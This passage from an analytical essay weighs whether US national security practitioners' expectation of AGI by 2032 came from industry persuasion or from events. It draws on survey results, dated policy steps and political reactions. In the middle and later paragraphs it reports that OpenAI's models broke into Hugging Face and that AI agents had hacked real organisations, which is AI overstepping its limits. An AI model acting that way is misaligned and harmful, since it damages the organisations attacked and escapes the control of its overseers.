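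The survey is still strong evidence for the modest claim that dozens of experienced people in American national security expect AGI within about six years. They said so in confidence and had no company shares to promote. Five years earlier, it would have been hard to imagine so many of them holding this view.

### Persuasion or events

The practitioners may have picked up the belief from people in and around the AI industry, or they may have watched what AI was doing and drawn their own conclusions.

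Some of the respondents' language points to the first. One, who advises on defence, complained that the national security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI", echoing an old slogan of Ilya Sutskever's. Others warned that the government depended on the companies for its understanding of AI. They said it lacked the staff to separate "promotional hype from technical reality" and had no good way of testing models itself. Marcus had made the same charge more bluntly a year earlier, writing that the industry had fooled many officials who were not technical experts.

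If these respondents are right, officials' agreement with the companies is only weak evidence that the companies are right. A hundred practitioners who learned about AI from the same briefings would count as only a few independent opinions.

Dates help distinguish the explanations, because officials cannot have reacted to events that had not happened yet. Buchanan's group formed its view in 2020, when the public evidence consisted of smooth trend curves and a text generator. The commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style program in 2024 without showing that AGI was near. Persuasion, or hiring people who already believed in short timelines, explains both better than a reaction to events does.

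By 2026 there was much more visible evidence of AI progress. The survey opened three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was alarmingly good at finding weaknesses in software. Among respondents who answered the cybersecurity questions, 92% thought that AI agents could already find such weaknesses on their own. Several respondents wrote that their timelines had become shorter in recent months, as we would expect if they were reacting to events. People who defend computer networks for a living could also understand what these capabilities meant without hearing it from someone in San Francisco.

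On 21 July, six days after the last survey response, OpenAI disclosed the best-known event, its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in therefore can't explain why practitioners expected AGI by 2032. It also can't explain the June executive order or the withdrawal of Anthropic's models.

It clearly affected what politicians did next. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. On 4 August Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, called for mandatory rules. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026) gave two reasons, which he treated as parts of the same warning: AI models had hacked real organisations, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for help in controlling the pace.

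That combination is probably typical. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after the disclosure, so the breach made the letter's warning easier to believe, and the letter explained to politicians what the breach meant. If people had not spent years talking about loss of control, Congress might have treated the incident as an ordinary hacking case with an unusual culprit. The letter might also have looked like another complaint from an excitable industry had the incident not come first.

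Events like these still give officials less evidence about AGI than they may seem to. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers is dangerous whether or not it will ever match a good lawyer or nurse. A senator could support every measure of 2026, from early access to outside auditors, only because they fear hacking by current models. The practitioners' date of 2032 depends on a further inference, from skill at attacking computers to skill at everything. Insiders are accused of making this inference too quickly because they work with software, and many of the practitioners may have learned it from them.

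The institute could learn more by surveying the same 111 people again, now that they have had several months to think about the Hugging Face breach and the accord. It could also ask how many people they know at AI companies or at organisations that Open Philanthropy funds, and put the same questions to officials who respond to cyberattacks but have never worked on AI policy. If both groups have moved their dates earlier by a similar amount, the events of 2026 probably persuaded them. If only the well-connected have done so, the belief is still spreading mainly by word of mouth.
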